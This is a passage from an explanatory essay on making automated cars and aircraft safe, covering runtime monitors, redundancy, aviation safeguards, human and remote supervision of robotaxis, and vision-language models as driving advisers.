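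Driving and flying are harder, because nobody can simply check whether a steering command is correct. In Sha's solution, a monitor accepts the complex controller's command if the simple controller could still rescue the machine afterward, and rejects it otherwise.

The monitor has to make that decision while the machine can still be saved. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 mph. It has not hit anything, but no controller could save it. The recoverable region is the set of positions and speeds from which the simple controller can avoid the wall, and the monitor has to act while the car is still inside it.

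A car approaching a wall at 20 m/s, with a simple controller that brakes at 4 m/s², needs 20² / 8, or 50 metres, to stop. But if the monitor checks only ten times a second, and the complex controller might accelerate at 3 m/s² between checks, the car could travel 2 metres and reach 20.3 m/s by the next check. It would then need 51.5 metres to stop. The monitor therefore has to take over about 53.5 metres from the wall, because waiting until 50 could be too late.

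Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a practical example. Its normal flight-control software is complex and performs well in a wide range of conditions. Its secondary software uses control laws from the older 747, which had flown for more than 25 years when he wrote. The normal software is supposed to keep the aircraft within the region where the secondary software could fly it. MCAS had no such limit and could keep pushing the nose down based on readings from a single sensor.

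Simplex is attractive for AI because engineers can retrain or replace the complex controller without verifying the monitor again. They do have to trust the monitor and, in the original design, the simple backup controller. Mehmood et al. (2021) describe a version in which engineers need not trust the backup controller. That controller proposes a sequence of commands in advance, and the system keeps a stored sequence ready to use. Even so, Hobbs and colleagues say that this kind of monitoring should add to engineers' confidence in the complex controller and cannot replace that confidence.

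### Redundancy and restricted conditions

Redundancy means having more than one way to do a job, so that a single failure does no harm. If two independent systems each miss one pedestrian in 10,000, both should miss the same pedestrian only once in 100 million.

That calculation holds only if the two systems' misses are independent. Suppose that one in ten of the misses happens because the scene is hard for any system, such as when a pedestrian in dark clothes crosses in heavy rain. About one pedestrian in 100,000 will then be missed by both systems, a thousand times as many as multiplying the two miss rates suggests.

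Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want at least two independent systems to detect every object. They claim that validating their design's perception for a target of one death in a billion hours would take only about 100,000 hours of driving data. Bloomfield and Rushby, computer scientists who specialise in safety-critical systems, object to this kind of argument. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), they write that it is not feasible to show that two perception systems fail independently, and that there is no strong reason to believe they do. They ask whether any system's training data would have included a pedestrian thrown under a car's wheels, as happened with Cruise. They still recommend using different systems, because a second one usually catches some of the first one's mistakes, but they would not multiply the systems' failure probabilities.

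Restricting the operating conditions removes some hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that a shuttle bus with its own track would not need sophisticated AI to recognise other road users, just as a lift does not. They also describe a drone that must stay within a permitted block of airspace. An ordinary navigation system can detect when the drone is about to leave the block, and an ordinary guidance system can turn it back, however strange the AI's decisions are.

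### Where margins have worked

Airliners have landed themselves in fog since the 1960s. Radio transmitters near the runway send out one beam marking the centreline and another marking the descent path, and the autopilot follows both. Close to the ground, it uses height readings from a radio altimeter to time when it raises the nose for touchdown. For the thickest fog, an aircraft needs duplicate equipment so that it can complete the landing after a failure. Controllers also leave larger gaps between aircraft and keep vehicles away from places where they could disturb the beams. Fog does not affect the autopilot because it doesn't use a view of the runway, but it depends completely on the beams, the altimeter and the people who keep the runway clear.

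#### The F-16s that pull up by themselves

In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. Hobbs and colleagues describe how a safety monitor, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), then rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

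Auto GCAS follows the Simplex pattern, with the pilot as the unverified controller. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the system uses precise navigation, data on the aircraft's performance and a stored map of the terrain to predict a collision. It waits until the last moment to act, presumably to avoid interrupting pilots who are flying low on purpose. Pilots can also override it.

Lockheed Martin, which developed the system with the US Air Force and NASA, credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. The company still used those figures in December 2026, when JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system* quoted them as a minimum. The EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* adds three F-22s. Counting a "save" requires a judgement about what would otherwise have happened, and the organisations that supplied the numbers have an interest in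 the system. But it is hard to see how the unconscious pilot in the Arizona case would have recovered in time. Crashes of undamaged aircraft into the ground account for 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths, by the Air Force's figures, so this narrow safeguard addresses most of the danger.

#### An emergency landing in Colorado

Garmin's Autoland is a more ambitious system for small aircraft. If the pilot cannot fly, a passenger can start it by pressing a button, or it can start by itself. It chooses a suitable runway, communicates with air traffic control and lands.

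Its first use in a real emergency came on 20 December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers suddenly lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado. The operator told ABC News that both pilots put on their oxygen masks at once (*Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland in 1st emergency use*, 2025). According to The Air Current, the aircraft was climbing through 23,000 feet, and Autoland engaged automatically along with a mode that makes the aircraft descend when cabin pressure is too low. The aircraft landed safely near Denver.

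The pilots were conscious throughout. According to AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision*, they chose to leave the system in control while it broadcast automated messages that the pilot was incapacitated. The design assumption that the pilot was incapacitated was false, but the error favored safety because it gave controllers good reason to keep other aircraft away.

Daleo (2026) reports in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* that this was still the only recorded real-world activation as of October 2026. One success shows that the system can work outside tests, but it provides very little evidence of how reliable the system is. A system that failed half the time would still have an even chance of working the first time it was needed.

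#### Why these systems could do without understanding

None of these systems has to interpret a scene. The ground stays where the map shows it, and radio signals give the runway's position. Each system also has an action that is almost always safe. An F-16 about to hit the ground should pull up, whatever the pilot intended, because the sky above is usually empty. An aircraft in an emergency should land on a runway that other people have cleared for it.

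The aviation record is therefore good evidence that machines can be trusted without common sense when engineers can measure the danger directly and know a safe way to escape it. Driving on a city street often meets neither condition.

### The guard also has to see

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two ways of making a system with AI safe. From what they call the dependability perspective, engineers trust the AI as little as possible and surround it with simpler components that they understand almost completely. From the trustworthiness perspective, engineers try to show that the AI itself deserves confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer the first but think a car needs some of both.

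The difficulty is perception. The drone's guard can read the drone's position from a navigation system, but a car's guard needs the positions of other cars, cyclists and pedestrians, which usually only machine learning can provide. If the guard uses the same model of the scene as the main software, it will make the same mistakes. If the software misses a cyclist, for example, the RSS formula has no speed or position for her and so requires no gap. The car may then hit her even though the proof is still valid.

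Engineers can build a guard without machine learning, for example a radar that triggers the brakes when something solid is close ahead. Volvo's simulations of the Tempe crash suggest that even a standard emergency-braking system can help a great deal. But Bloomfield and Rushby point out that forward collisions make up only some of the 37 categories of human drivers' accidents in one American study. In tests by the American Automobile Association, automatic braking on recent cars helped somewhat with rear-end collisions but not at all with side-on collisions at junctions. A crude guard also brakes late and hard, and sometimes unnecessarily.

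So engineers have to choose between a guard they can verify, which may intervene too roughly, and a smoother one they cannot verify. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest combining them, as nuclear power stations do. A station has a normal control system, then a limitation system that keeps the plant within a safe range, and finally a shutdown system that engineers have verified to a much higher standard. In a car, a second AI system with its own perception could correct most of the main system's mistakes early and gently, so that the simple emergency brake would rarely have to act.

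Suppose the main software takes an object on the road for an empty cardboard box and plans to drive over it. The emergency brake and the second system would both treat the object as an unknown obstruction, without having to identify it or its contents. The brake would stop the car abruptly, but the second system could change lanes early enough to make that unnecessary.

### Keeping every distance and still being wrong

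Suppose a driverless car has entered a closed freeway lane. It stays well behind a works lorry, passes the cones without touching any and keeps below the speed limit. It has kept every distance that RSS requires, and a monitor that checks for collisions would not intervene. The car is still in the wrong place, as Waymo's cars were in California. The margin is based on positions and speeds, so it does not reflect the purpose of the cones, which is to keep traffic away from workers.

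This gap is common in monitors for cars. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that existing designs focus on avoiding collisions, staying on the drivable surface and confirming that the next manoeuvre is possible. It proposes a monitor that also checks the wider journey, including whether the car will stay out of restricted areas.

That works well if someone has marked the area on the car's map. If a crew closed a lane ten minutes ago, the car has to work out the boundary from the cones. In a police traffic break, the restricted area is everything beyond a moving patrol car, and the only sign is how the officer is driving. Engineers can write a rule for this too, but only after they have learned about traffic breaks.

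Even then, ordinary collision margins still protect any worker the car detects in time.

### When stopping is not safe

Simplex relies on a simple controller that can always bring the machine to safety. For a lift, that usually means stopping. A car also needs a safe place to stop. Cruise's taxi was pulling over to reach one when it dragged the woman beneath it.

Engineers might try to solve this by adding more margins, such as a safe gap behind the car as well as in front. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues explain that they did not require a car to speed up when another approaches fast from behind, because the car ahead might be braking at the same time. One rule would then require acceleration and the other braking. The software would have to consider all the vehicles together and could no longer simply obey the strictest limit.

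In RSS, the car behind is normally responsible for the gap. RSS aims to ensure that an automated car never *causes* an accident, since no car in the middle of traffic can guarantee that others won't hit it. That is a reasonable way to divide responsibility, but it is a weaker standard than safety. If a car brakes for no good reason and is hit from behind, its passenger can still be injured, even if the car behind is responsible.

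### What engineers can do about the gaps

Engineers can respond to these limits by keeping wider margins around anything the software cannot identify. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a safety system that surrounds every object with a generous "safety box" without trying to tell a bicycle from a pedestrian. At Tempe, Uber's software kept changing its classification of Elaine Herzberg and lost its record of her path each time. A box large enough to allow for movement in any direction would not have depended on how the software classified her.

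The box can be too large to be practical. If an unknown object might move at 2 metres a second, the box has to extend 6 metres in every direction to cover the next three seconds. On a narrow street with people on both pavements, these boxes would cover the whole road and the car could not move. Shrinking them safely takes some common sense, because the software has to know that a person waiting for a bus will probably stay put and that a child chasing a ball will not.

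Slowing down is often a better way to widen the margin. With a half-second response and braking at 8 m/s², a car needs about 67 metres to stop from 65 mph but only 13 from 25 mph. A car that slows whenever it *might* be in a work zone gives a hidden worker much more protection, even if it has misunderstood the cones. But slowing on a fast road raises the risk of being hit from behind, and the car must first notice that something is unusual.

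Another response is to avoid whole classes of road. Steven Shladover, an engineer who has worked on transport technology for more than 50 years, argues in Scientific American's *We Need Smarter Driverless Vehicle Regulations* that companies should have to prevent their systems from operating anywhere they have not been shown to be safe. He also wants explicit safety rules in the software alongside machine learning. Waymo's withdrawal from freeways is one such limit on where cars operate, and it works at once, without anyone having to teach the cars what a closure means.

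Restricting where a car drives is less useful when the hazard can turn up on any road. Waymo can keep its cars off freeways, but not off every street where a water main might burst or a police officer might direct traffic. Restrictions also make the service less valuable. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a finer-grained approach, with several simple guards that each suit a narrow set of conditions. Radar and emergency braking might suit dense traffic, while longer-range cameras and speed control might suit a highway. The car would then need a reliable way to recognise which conditions it was in. They think this recognition task is fairly simple and might not need AI, but the approach is still a proposal, and nobody has yet shown that it works on public roads.

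Engineers can also learn from incidents and recalls. Aviation has improved this way for decades, and a software update can correct one car's mistake across a whole fleet. This works best when an incident reveals a missing check that would cover many situations, such as the comparison of two sensors that MCAS lacked. Work zones have been harder because cones, signs and crews appear in new arrangements every day, and Waymo's cars entered closed lanes again after each correction. A fix that made cars enter closed lanes more slowly would be worth having even if it did not keep them out.

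Learning from incidents also assumes that people will survive the first one, as they did on Qantas flight 72. The first 737 MAX crash killed everyone on board, and its lessons came too late to prevent a second fatal crash.

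## Can a human supply the judgement the machine lacks?

When margins and rules don't cover a situation, most designs fall back on a person. This may be someone supervising from the driver's seat or the cockpit, an operator in an operations centre who answers the machine's queries, or a police officer who has to move a stalled car out of the way. People have the common sense that the machine lacks, but whether they can use it depends on what they can see, how much time they have and how many machines need them at once.

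### The supervisor in the seat

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in a 1983 paper, *Ironies of Automation*, why supervising a machine is hard. Designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, but they leave people the parts they could not work out how to automate, which are often the hardest. The operator also has to check a system that the designers installed because it does the job better. Skills fade without practice, so a person who takes over only in emergencies is out of practice when the task is most difficult.

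Bainbridge cited research showing that even a highly motivated person cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens. Suppose a driver-assistance system makes one dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles. Someone who drives 40 miles a day will go 250 days on average before it happens, then have a few seconds to react. If engineers make such mistakes ten times rarer, the wait grows to almost seven years, and the driver will probably be even less ready. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

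A person who knows that a machine needs supervision may still be unable to supervise it for hours. Cummings attributes the deaths in several Tesla crashes and at Tempe to inattentive drivers who did not realise that the cars still needed their judgement. That explanation is incomplete, because Uber had trained and paid the Tempe operator to watch the road.

People vary widely in how quickly they take back control from an automated car. In a 2017 simulator study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, 26 drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to do so at 70 mph when there was no emergency. At that speed, a car covers about 60 metres in the shorter time and 800 in the longer. A 2019 review of 129 studies, by Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues, found that people took over faster when the situation was urgent and more slowly when they were holding a device or looking away from the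 road. These times measure how soon people act, and a driver who has grabbed the wheel may still not understand what is wrong.

Pilots have far more training than drivers, but they too can fail when they suddenly have to take control. On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 with 228 people on board, was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected because the readings no longer agreed. This was a reasonable response to bad data, and better than the autothrottle's at Amsterdam. But the flight-control computers also switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling.

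The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. The airspeed readings recovered within about a minute, but the crew never worked out what was happening. The stall warning made the situation harder to understand. The computers silenced it when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, so lowering the nose, the correct response, could set it off again. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and everyone on board died.

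The pilots probably only needed to keep the nose and engine power roughly where they were. The BEA, which investigated the crash, found that they had not been trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed readings. They also had hardly any practice at it, because the autopilot normally flew the plane at that height.

Supervision is more defensible during testing. Since California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, the company has continued testing there with specialists behind the wheel, according to CBS News. These supervisors know which mistakes to expect. They also have an employer that can limit their hours and check that they are watching, as Uber could have done at Tempe, while a car owner on a long commute does not.

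### What a remote assistant does

Remote assistance avoids the problem of boredom because the staff do not watch the cars. Waymo explained in a February 2026 letter to Senator Edward Markey that when the car's software meets something ambiguous, it sends a question to an available agent with the right certification. The agent answers it and returns to the pool. Some questions are as simple as whether the car is clean, while others call for a path around an obstacle. The exchange takes seconds on average.

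The agent's answer is only advice, because Waymo's software keeps control of the steering and brakes while it waits and can reject a suggestion. In one example, the car delayed following a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. Waymo says the software resolves the vast majority of its requests for help before an agent replies. According to Zoox's letter, its agents can see and hear what the car's sensors pick up and see what the car is about to do.

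Some companies go beyond remote assistance. Tesla's remote staff can drive a car at up to 10 mph, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Delays in the video link are much more dangerous when staff are driving the car. Waymo has a tool that can prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, but said in February that it had used the tool only in training.

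Waymo told the senator that its ratio of staff to vehicles was confidential, but its *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one agent for every 43. The number of cars on the road per agent would be lower, since some cars are always charging or parked.

The same figures limit how much help the cars can get. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, and the cars gave about 400,000 rides a week. Even if the agents never rested, they could spend an average of less than two minutes on each ride, so people are clearly not driving Waymo's cars remotely. But that is enough time for many short answers, and all seven companies Markey's office asked refused to disclose how often their staff help.

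### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut off power to almost a third of San Francisco, including traffic lights. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers should. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo reported that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. At some of them, the software first requested confirmation from a human agent that the car should go. Waymo had added this check as a precaution early on, when it had far fewer cars.

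Waymo (2026) gave the timeline in a filing with California's utilities regulator. Signals began to fail around noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above normal and the agents fell behind. Some cars stood at dark junctions until someone answered. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m., almost six hours after the first signals failed, and started parking the cars or sending them back to depots faster. It had been recalling some since about 3 p.m., but only because its own buildings had lost power.

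Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. After more than 96 percent of these stops, the car drove on by itself. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, which mistakes the number of stops for the number of cars. Waymo points out that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. But someone had to retrieve a car in person at least 63 times.

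According to SFCTA, at least three Waymo cars got in the way of emergency crews. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. Others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut. At a hearing in March, a city supervisor showed video of fire engines and city buses stuck behind Waymo's cars, as Wang (2026) reports in *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage*.

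In early January, a Waymo representative told the utilities regulator that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", but called the number of stoppages a trade secret, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The company released the number three weeks later.

The cars had the relevant rule and could apply it, but they seem to have missed a simple inference. A driver who has passed several dark signals in a row realises that the power is out and stops wondering about the next one. Waymo's software could apparently treat each junction as a new problem. The company has since created a way to mark a whole area as blacked out, so that cars there need to send fewer queries, and added an alert for sudden increases in queries about dark signals.

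Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure. He seems right about the staffing and the late suspension, but the cars' software also determined where they waited. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith writes that a car is arguably only a Level 3 system if it pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not. A Level 4 car has to keep moving safely or reach a minimal risk condition without anyone's help.

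The trucking company Aurora (2026) rightly says that its driverless lorries should be safe even if nobody answers them, for example by pulling off the freeway. Waymo's cars similarly look for a safe place to pull over if they lose their connection. In San Francisco, the agents were still answering, but too slowly, and the cars waited where they were. The late answers may therefore have caused more obstruction than a lost connection would have.

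### Why the queue grew so fast

An example with invented numbers shows how a well-staffed operations centre can be overwhelmed within minutes. Suppose 800 cars are on the road and 20 agents are on duty. Each question takes an agent 30 seconds on average, so together the agents can answer 40 a minute. On an ordinary day, each car needs an answer once an hour, independently of the others.

The fleet then sends about 13 questions a minute, and about seven of the 20 agents are busy at any moment. Under the standard call-centre staffing formula, only about one question in 40,000 has to wait for a free agent. A manager seeing these figures might reasonably conclude that the centre is overstaffed.

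Now suppose a power cut makes every car need an answer once every ten minutes of driving. If no car had to wait, the fleet would send 80 questions a minute, twice as many as the agents can answer. Waiting cars do not send new questions, so the queue stops growing once the remaining cars send only 40 a minute:

(800 − cars waiting) / 10 = 40, so cars waiting = 400

Half the fleet is now standing still. Since the agents answer 40 questions a minute, each car waits about ten minutes. About 350 cars would already be waiting after the first 20 minutes. A sixfold increase in questions raises the typical wait from almost nothing to ten minutes.

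The agents could just about keep up if the company doubled their number, halved the number of questions or took half the cars off the road. Waymo reduces the questions by marking blacked-out areas. Zoox says in its letter that it monitors how busy its agents are and makes fewer cars available if necessary. Reducing the number of available cars works best early on, because a car already stuck in a junction can't easily leave.

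The example is too optimistic in one way, because a waiting car can delay others. Smith noticed in pictures from San Francisco that some Waymo cars were blocking others. Staff may then have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system handles each car's request separately. Smith also points out that if the power cut had taken down all wireless communications, no remote assistance could have reached the cars.

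A remedy for one kind of shared event may not help with the next. On 4 July 2026, more than six months after the power cut, Waymo's cars caused what KQED calls a "traffic meltdown" during San Francisco's Independence Day celebrations. Marking an area as blacked out would not have prevented this. It is unclear whether the remote staff fell behind again. The mayor asked the state to require proof that driverless cars are ready for large crowds and unusual traffic.

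### A wrong answer in Austin

Remote help can also fail when there is no queue. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, a Waymo car in Austin stopped near a loading school bus on 12 January 2026 and sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Four other vehicles had passed the bus while the Waymo waited, and the vehicle behind it then followed it past.

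All seven companies assured Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but his report cites the bus incident as a reason for doubt. Software can check advice only against what it has already worked out. For example, it can refuse a path that would hit a cyclist it has detected. But it requested help with the bus because it had not settled the question, so it had little basis for rejecting a wrong answer. The protection is therefore weakest when the car relies on a human for common sense.

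Markey's office also asks whether the agent lacked a US driving licence or was looking at an outdated picture. Neither seems likely. Waymo's agents with foreign licences work in the Philippines. The typical delay to its US centres is about 0.15 seconds, and the bus stayed in place long enough for six vehicles to pass it.

The NTSB has not yet explained the agent's mistake. Waymo judges its agents on both the speed and accuracy of their answers, which could encourage haste, though nothing published shows that it did here. Passing a school bus while it is loading could kill a child, whereas waiting behind one unnecessarily only causes a short delay. Waymo could therefore require a second agent to agree before a car passes anything that looks like a school bus.

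### People who have to overrule the machine

Someone at the scene often understands the situation better than the software or a remote agent does, but needs a way to act on that understanding. Pilots can normally override the automation, although designers have sometimes restricted this, as they did on the aircraft that overran the runway at Warsaw. At Amsterdam and on the 737 MAX, the automation undid the pilots' corrections. An override is useful only if the automation does not undo it and the person knows when to use it.

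Police officers and firefighters are in a worse position than pilots, because they encounter the machine by chance while doing another job. Waymo said in December 2025 that it had trained more than 25,000 first responders to deal with its cars. But when a car was in the way during the power cut, the city's emergency dispatchers had to call a company hotline. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that they made 31 calls and once spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo told the city that the surge in its cars' requests for human help had also delayed answers on the hotline.

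First responders moved at least two cars by hand that day, and a police officer in Austin later did the same to let an ambulance through. They could do this because the cars have a steering wheel and pedals. Tesla's Cybercab has neither, so getting it out of the way would depend on its software, a remote operator or a tow truck.

San Francisco's officials say that clearing stalled cars is not the city's job, and Waymo's representatives acknowledged at the March hearing that the company relies too much on first responders. A California law, AB 1777, also lets emergency crews electronically mark off the area around an incident, and companies have to keep their cars out. The cars then don't need to interpret a row of fire engines, but someone still has to mark the area during an emergency, and the message has to get through.

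### When help hides the weakness

The NTSB reports that after a Waymo car hit the child in Santa Monica, an agent in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb. The car had already braked and stopped by itself, so no one's safety depended on how quickly the agent reacted. The agent supplied an understanding, missing from the software, of what should happen after a child has been hurt. Human help is a safeguard in cases like this, where the vehicle is safe while it waits and the person has time to understand the scene.

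Remote staff cannot help a car whose software does not detect that it needs help. Waymo's cars drove into flooded roads and closed freeway lanes without stopping to wait for an answer. Even an operations centre with unlimited staff and perfect judgement would therefore miss some of the most dangerous misunderstandings. Waymo says its cars request help less often per mile than they used to. That may mean the software handles more situations correctly, but cars would also request help less often if their software had become overconfident. To find out which explanation is right, the company would have to check a sample of the cases in which its cars did not request help.

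Regulators have so far relied mostly on descriptions of how companies will handle disruptions. In May 2026, the California Public Utilities Commission's staff asked Waymo for its procedures during major disruptions, according to *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026). Waymo described its response teams and how it would communicate with riders. The staff approved its expansion in August, six weeks after the trouble on 4 July. San Diego's transit agency had objected that stalled cars could block its trolley tracks. The staff ruled this outside the scope of their review because the DMV is responsible for whether the cars can operate safely on the road.

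After the San Francisco power cut, Koopman said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should demand "some sort of proof that the earthquake scenario will be handled properly". An earthquake could knock out traffic lights, block roads and cut wireless links all at once. A company could rehearse part of this by withholding remote staff's answers from a group of test cars and recording where the cars stop.

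## Do language models give vehicles the common sense they lacked?

Most of the knowledge that the failed cars lacked has been written down. Many web pages explain that floodwater carries cars away, and driving manuals tell people to obey an officer who is directing traffic. A vision-language model learns from much of this material during its general training on text and images, before it learns to drive. It might therefore recognise the danger of a flooded road even if no car in the fleet has encountered one.

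In *A Survey of Reasoning in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026) use the example of a ball rolling into the street to show what common sense could add. A conventional system may treat the ball as a small moving object to avoid, while a system with everyday knowledge can infer that a child may be chasing it and slow down before any child is in view. They argue that weak reasoning now limits driverless cars in rare situations more than weak perception does. Waymo's recalls mostly fit that view, since its cars usually detected the bus, the water or the officer but responded wrongly.

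If this works, it is a much broader remedy than a recall, because a language model supplies a huge number of facts in advance, while a recall adds one missing fact after an incident. In Koopman's terms, a road with 100,000 kinds of surprise could become more like a road with 100.

### What the models know

Most claims that AI lacks common sense were about earlier systems, and written tests no longer support them in their old form. In HellaSwag, a test from 2019, the test-taker picks which of four endings best continues a description of an ordinary scene. People get about 95 percent right, and OpenAI reported the same for GPT-4 in 2023. Nine people averaged 83.7 percent on SimpleBench, a later test made up of trick questions about physical and social situations. The best model scored about 42 percent in autumn 2024, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored about 76 percent a year later. Given the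 progress since then, people probably have little advantage left on such written puzzles.

Street scenes are harder for the models. For *nuReasoning*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 20,000 twenty-second clips of unusual driving from the test fleet of the driverless-car company Motional in Las Vegas, Pittsburgh, Los Angeles and Boston. They then asked several models 16,437 questions about such clips. The table compares Gemini 3.1 Pro, a large general model from early 2026, with a much smaller model that they trained on their own clips.

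| Task | Gemini 3.1 Pro, no extra training | Qwen3.5-9B, trained on the clips |
|---|---|---|
| Choose an answer about positions and distances | 69.2% | 93.3% |
| Choose an answer about motion | 72.9% | 92.5% |
| Choose the right driving decision | 54.9% | 74.4% |
| Judge how risky a different action would be | 38.3% | 83.4% |
| Give a position or distance as a number | 3.9% | 37.2% |
| Give the coordinates of an object | 2.4% | 52.2% |

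Part of the gap may come from the labels, because the small model, unlike Gemini, had been trained to distinguish "suboptimal" from "unsafe" as the annotators did. The larger models of late 2026 would probably score higher too. But Gemini was far better at picking a described answer than at working out where things were, and a car needs to do both. Every model failed to predict where other road users would be over the next five seconds, with or without the training.

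A right answer also doesn't prove that a model used the picture. DriveBench (2025), by Shaoyuan Xie, Lingdong Kong and colleagues, tested 12 vision-language models on roughly 20,000 questions about driving scenes, using clear images, degraded images and no images at all. The models often kept giving plausible answers when the image was poor or missing, apparently from general knowledge and cues in the question. If a question asks what a car should do about a pedestrian ahead, "slow down" is a good guess with no picture. Newer models may rely on the picture more, but questions that can be answered from general knowledge can't test whether they do. Such guessing is most likely to mislead a car in an unusual scene, where the usual answer is wrong.

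Written tests also leave out time pressure and repetition. A model answering a test question doesn't have to finish before a moving vehicle reaches a hazard. Repetition matters because even a low error rate produces regular mistakes across a fleet. To use invented numbers, a model that correctly interpreted 99.9 percent of stopped school buses would have an outstanding test score, but a fleet using it that met 20,000 of them a week would still get 20 wrong every week of term.

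### A slow adviser beside a fast planner

Waymo handles the time problem by running two models side by side, as it explains in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025):

1. A fast model combines camera, lidar and radar data over time and produces a list of objects, along with more detailed internal data.
2. A slower vision-language model interprets the camera images. Waymo trained it using Google's Gemini and then on its own driving data.
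3. A third component, the "world decoder", takes in both outputs, predicts what other road users will do and generates a path for the car.
4. A separate validation layer checks the path before the car follows it.

Waymo gives the example of a vehicle on fire. The lane beside it may be clear, so a planner that considers only free space would drive past. The language model can add a signal that prompts the car to turn round or take another route. The flooded road in San Antonio was a similar problem, because nothing solid blocked the way but there was good reason not to go on.

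The fast model is there for emergencies. "Milliseconds really matter" when, for example, an object appears from behind a parked car, Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov said in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the language model's output as "hints", for instance about what an officer's hand signals mean. It adds that such models are too slow for real-time control and have too little spatial awareness on their own, which agrees with Gemini's scores on the *nuReasoning* questions.

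The full-size models are also too big to run in the car. Waymo trains large "teacher" models, then smaller "student" models to imitate them, and only the students run in the car. Waymo says the students keep the teachers' superior performance. But a student learns from a limited set of examples, so it is most at risk of losing knowledge about scenes too rare to appear in that set. Waymo's descriptions give no figures for such scenes.

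University researchers have built similar advisers. In *HERMES* (Tang, You and colleagues, 2026), a large model writes notes about hazards and suggested manoeuvres, and a small planner uses them along with the camera images. The large model is meant to run in the cloud, but the researchers computed its notes beforehand, so their experiments did not test whether the advice would reach a moving car in time.

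### A model that writes before it steers

Nvidia, which supplies chips and software to carmakers, took the other route in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025). Alpamayo is a vision-language-action model, meaning that one system takes in images and produces both words and a path:

1. It receives images from several cameras and a record of the car's recent movement.
2. Its language model writes a short explanation that links a decision to its causes, such as slowing down because a pedestrian is about to cross.
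3. A second network, the action decoder, starts with 64 random pairs of numbers and refines them in ten steps. It uses the language model's internal data to predict each correction.
4. Each finished pair gives an acceleration and a curvature for one tenth of a second, and simple equations of motion turn the pairs into a path.

The arithmetic in the last two steps is short:

new values = old values + 0.1 × predicted correction

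next speed = speed + 0.1 × acceleration

next heading = heading + curvature × distance covered in that tenth of a second

For the explanations used in training, Nvidia had annotators mark what mattered in the two seconds before a decision, choose the decision from a fixed list, and write a sentence connecting the two. They could not cite a pedestrian who appeared only after the decision. OpenAI's GPT-5 and similar models produced most of the explanations in much the same way. In a final round of training, Nvidia rewarded the model for good reasoning, for good paths and for agreement between the two.

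Alpamayo-R1 planned up to 12 percent more accurately in difficult cases than a version that produced only a path. In simulation, it left the road 35 percent less often and had 25 percent fewer close encounters. In a test car, it needed 99 milliseconds per decision, during which a car moving at 20 metres a second travels about 2 metres. These are Nvidia's own results, and the 12 percent figure is a maximum, so the typical gain was smaller.

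Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are also building single networks that turn sensor data into steering, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Waymo's Srikanth Thirumalai told Axios that pure systems of this type do not meet Waymo's safety standard at its scale. Waymo competes with these companies and based this judgment on its own tests.

### Does the car do what it wrote?

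*Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) describes Alpamayo's reasoning as "correctly reflected" in the path it then generates. In *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) checked whether this is true of ten models, including two later versions of Alpamayo.

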